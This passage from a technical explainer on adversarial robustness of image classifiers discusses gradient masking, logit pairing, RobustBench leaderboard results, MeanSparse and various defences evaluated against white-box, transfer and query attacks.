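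Transfer attacks reduced accuracy less than direct ones. Zhang and colleagues tested both on a version of the network trained with less weight on robustness, which had a clean accuracy of 88.64%. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended network lowered its accuracy to 87.60%, and those computed on a network trained with Mądry's method lowered it to 70.14%. PGD on the network's own gradients lowered it to 49.14%.

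### The collapse of logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a defence that looks very similar to TRADES. It adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the network's raw scores, or logits, on a clean image and on the altered version. The paper claimed the best results of its time on ImageNet, with 27.9% robust accuracy against targeted attacks with full access to the network. Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured 0.6% under the same kind of attack.

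The defence had made the loss surface bumpy around each image, so gradient attacks with few steps got stuck before reaching nearby adversarial examples. Running the same kind of attack for more steps found them. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes the same problem in its title.

A network can also reduce the pairing penalty without moving its decision boundary, by shrinking its scores. Suppose its two highest scores are 12 and 9 on a clean image, which it classifies correctly. On an altered version, the same two classes score 8 and 10, and the network gets the answer wrong. The two pairs of scores are 4.1 apart. Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces that distance to 0.041 without changing either answer. The rest of the loss discourages such extreme shrinking, but a milder form could still lower the penalty.

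The original results suggested this. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that robustness also seemed to improve when the designers paired unrelated clean images or simply penalised large scores. Neither method uses adversarial examples, so neither gives the network information about where its decision boundary is too close to an image.

TRADES has a similar loophole in principle, because class probabilities also become more alike as the raw scores shrink. But while logit pairing picks an altered image that raises the ordinary classification loss, TRADES looks for the one on which the outputs differ most, and penalises that difference. This may help, but the stronger reason to trust TRADES is that its accuracy under AutoAttack was only a few points below the claimed figure.

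### When less access gives a stronger attack

An attacker with full access can also run every black-box attack, so a tester should suspect gradient masking if a transfer or label-only attack fools the classifier on more images than a gradient attack does within the same perturbation limit.

Besides masking, the cause may be that the gradient attack had too few steps or a bug, like the Brendel–Bethge runs in AttackBench that computed almost no gradients. A quick check is to run the same attack on an undefended model, where it should succeed on nearly every image.

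RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model that adds a neural ODE (a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation) to an adversarially trained network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. When the evaluation also included adversarial examples transferred from the original network, this fell to 64.20%, although computing those examples required no gradients from the added layer. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the added layer appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost five points but actually lowered it.

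A model isn't necessarily robust just because white-box attacks on it succeed more often than black-box attacks. Suppose a model has masked gradients and a true robust accuracy of zero. PGD might leave 50% of images correctly classified, a transfer attack from a badly chosen surrogate 70%, and a short run of random queries 80%. PGD is the strongest of the three, as expected, but all of them are too weak to reveal that the model has no robustness. Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can expose masked gradients only if the black-box attacks are good.

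*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automatically checks for gradient masking. The tool detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations already known to have it. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 64%, so it is better used as an early warning than as a replacement for testing with varied attacks.

In 2020 Yinpeng Dong and his colleagues published a benchmark that tested defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against white-box, transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks. They found that the ranking of two defences could reverse when the perturbation limit or the number of attack steps changed, so they recommended comparing curves of accuracy across these settings instead of accuracy at a single setting. Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall and kept some robustness under distance metrics that weren't used in their training. The models tested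 are now old, but few later tests of defences have covered as many families of attack.

### The best results on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks models by their lowest reported robust accuracy, which can be lower than the AutoAttack figure. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from 2 April 2026, the top model under an L∞ limit of 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. In the same table, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and Mądry's 2018 network has 44.04%.

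This is a large improvement, but the attacker still changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong on 20% of images. The progress came from using larger networks and far more training images within adversarial training.

The second-placed model had a higher AutoAttack score than the leader. It uses MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after training that removes small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, all three MeanSparse models in the table below appeared more robust than the networks they modify. They appeared less robust than those networks when APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack, was combined with BPDA. BPDA replaces a step with a smooth approximation when the step's derivative is unusable. The figures for CIFAR-100, a similar data set with a hundred classes, come from RobustBench's table of 3 April 2026.

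| Network with MeanSparse | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Original network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

In all three cases, the stronger attack removed the whole improvement and slightly more. RobustBench marks some AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable, including those for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all, but it does not mark these three, so the warning can miss milder cases.

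Stronger attacks have had much less effect on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-10 table, they lowered these networks' results by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top model's result by 0.01 points and another model's by 0.06. Not every model has faced additional attacks, but those that have did not turn out to rely much on masking.

For ImageNet, the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. The top model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison based on RobustBench, is a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, which has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. Given the results for the other MeanSparse models, the AutoAttack figure may be slightly too high.

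Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse, and 79.7% on clean images. They tested only 1,000 images, so the 62.3% could easily be off by three points, and it doesn't show whether the model is better with or without MeanSparse. Both results suggest that a good defended model now withstands AutoAttack at this limit on roughly six photographs in ten.

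*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher figure, 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Bunzel's comparison evidently didn't include this model, since it would have led the list if tested at the same limit. If the result holds up, it is further evidence that scale improves robustness.

### What a robust accuracy leaves out

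A defended model also makes more mistakes when nobody attacks it. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same architecture, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the averages were 7.6 and 12.0 points, although many of these comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the same one. An operator who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the protection is not worth the lost accuracy.

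The scores also apply to only one distance measure and one perturbation limit. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten leading CIFAR-10 models for the worst case over several distance measures. A model trained against L∞ perturbations may offer much less protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

A decision boundary can be far from the input images and still not be where a person would put it. Reznik and colleagues searched over 130 numbers that control an image generator to find pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. The search used only class probabilities, so masked gradients couldn't affect it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 such pictures.

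The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time on average. This was inevitable, because exactly one of the two classifiers used for each picture matches whatever the person chooses. The results from 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they weren't made by slightly altering photographs. But they show that a classifier whose decision boundary is kept away from real photographs can still make many errors on other images.

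### Tuning against transfer and query attacks

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) looks for robustness in ordinary training settings rather than in adversarial examples. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network's weights. The study tests one transfer attack, which uses ten surrogates, and Square Attack with 500 queries per image, both under an L∞ limit of 8/255.

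When Zimmer and Karame lowered the learning rate for training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.0001, accuracy under a transfer attack rose from 0% to 48%, but accuracy under Square Attack fell from 26% to 13%. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%.

Training with a low learning rate tends to produce a network with a less smooth loss surface. Its gradients resemble those of surrogate models less, which has been proposed as the reason that perturbations computed on the surrogates transfer badly to it. But the low learning rate does not move the decision boundary further from the original image, and an attacker who can query the network finds a misclassified image closer to the original than with a higher learning rate.

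Searching over all the settings gave a better compromise, especially for ensembles that train each network on a different part of the data and average the networks' outputs.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, average over the settings tried | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Five networks on separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
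| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning is much faster than adversarial training, which Zimmer and Karame say can take up to 40 hours per model on a GPU. But adversarial training defended better against both attacks, by an average of 21 points, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

The main experiments include no decision-based or combined attacks, and they don't test the tuned networks with white-box attacks. The study also gives the surrogate and the queries to different attackers, but a real attacker may have both. Such an attacker could run the two attacks separately and keep any success. On the five tuned networks, this could leave accuracy anywhere from 6% to 44%, depending on how much the two attacks' successes overlap. If the attacks succeeded independently, accuracy would be about 27%. A search that starts from the transferred image could lower it further.

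The surrogates also used default training settings. An attacker who knew about the tuning could train surrogates the same way, and their gradients might then resemble the target's more closely. The same objection applies to the adversarially trained model, because ordinary surrogates match it poorly.

### Training by trial and error

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network predicts a class and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Half of the time, the training program replaces the prediction with a random class for exploration. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under PGD attack from 5.00% to 55.77%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.74% to 88.50%.

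Other attacks produced very different results. In the table, the transferred examples also come from PGD, and every figure is the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Training of the target | PGD on its own gradients | Transfer from an ordinary network | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00 | 5.81 | 7.18 | 11.60 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial examples | 4.96 | 9.53 | 5.74 | 19.55 |
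| Reinforcement learning | 55.77 | 8.29 | 7.92 | 11.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial examples | 48.63 | 30.88 | 22.56 | 32.41 |

The diagnostic clearly applies to the plain reinforcement-learning network. The network classified 56% of images correctly when the attacker had its gradients, but 8% when the attacker had only an ordinary surrogate network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary network's. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning only makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients and doesn't remove them.

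Their measurements also show why PGD fails. On the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps point in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, the cosine is about −0.2, so the steps partly cancel. The attack takes 250 steps of length 0.3. In a constant direction, it would reach its L2 limit of 7.0 in 24 steps, but if the directions were unrelated, all 250 steps would typically take it only about 4.7 from the original image. Zou and colleagues also attribute the failure to the small size of the gradients, but this version of PGD scales every gradient to the same length, so small gradients don't shorten its steps.

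The L2 limit of 7.0 should have raised doubts, because it is 14 times the usual limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If the pixel values of a typical image differ from grey by 0.25, a perturbation of that size is enough to fade the image halfway to a plain grey square. Given the known defences, it is implausible that a small network could withstand the most effective perturbation within this limit on more than half of its images.

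AutoAttack evidently ran with a tighter limit, because even the ordinary network classified more images correctly under it than under PGD. The drop from 56% to 12% on the reinforcement-learning network is even more striking because AutoAttack did better there while probably being allowed smaller changes.

Adding adversarial examples to the training raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training. Zou and colleagues describe this as two layers of defence, one that spoils the gradients and one that moves the boundary. The second layer appears to be real, since the network also resisted transferred examples better. But the same diagnostic shows that some of the apparent robustness is still gradient masking, because examples from an adversarially trained surrogate left only 22.56% of images correctly classified, while PGD on the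 network's own gradients left 48.63%.

The comparison also uses a weak form of adversarial training. Both versions trained on examples made in one gradient step, with a perturbation limit of 3/255. A network trained against a multi-step attack would have been a fairer comparison, especially since reinforcement learning took about 300 minutes on a network that normally trains in 20 minutes.

The tests covered gradient-based attacks, transfer attacks, the score-based Square Attack and one combined attack, FAB, which was run as part of AutoAttack. AutoAttack's results never rise from one part to the next, and FAB's match those of the preceding attack on all four networks, so the results are probably cumulative. If so, FAB fooled no additional images, and the last column of the table is for the whole ensemble. FAB wouldn't be expected to do well here because it relies on the target's own gradients,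 which are misleading. The main experiments include no decision-based attack and no boundary walk guided by a surrogate. The latter would be an obvious further test, since it could avoid relying on the target's gradients and attacks made on ordinary surrogates transfer so well to this model.

### Defences that randomise answers or watch queries

The 2018 rules excluded two kinds of defence that a real service could use. One adds randomness, for example by slightly changing each image before classifying it. This particularly hinders a boundary walk because it makes labels near the boundary unreliable. If the classifier gives its usual label for an image only 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 queries identifies that label about 85% of the time. A limit of 1,000 queries would allow only 40 such votes.

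In Dong's 2020 benchmark, randomised defences did better than others against attacks that depend on queries, which is consistent with noisy answers interfering with the attacker's search. These defences offer much less protection from an attacker with full access to the model, who can average the gradient over many random draws. In Croce and Hein's tests, randomised defences likewise had robust accuracies far below most of the published claims. Transfer attacks need no feedback from the target, so noisy answers don't interfere with their search, although randomisation may spoil some of the finished perturbations.

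RobustBench doesn't accept models that have a random component or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. Its maintainers explain that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. They make an exception for methods with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which allows a proof, correct with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the result. The protection comes from combining the answers, so it doesn't depend on making gradient attacks harder.

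The other kind of defence detects the runs of nearly identical queries that a boundary walk produces. Early detectors caught the standard query attacks reliably. In later studies, attackers who knew about a detector could often change their queries enough to avoid it, though this usually made the attack less efficient. Attackers who spread their queries over several accounts are harder to catch, unless the service compares queries across customers.

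Detectors that monitor queries have the least evidence when the attacker has a good surrogate. Petuum-CMU's transfer attack needed only three queries per image in 2018, too few to form much of a pattern. A combined attack leaves more evidence than a transfer attack but less than a pure boundary attack, and a better surrogate reduces the number of queries its boundary search needs. Monitoring queries is therefore most useful against attackers who have to learn everything from the target, and it works better alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it.
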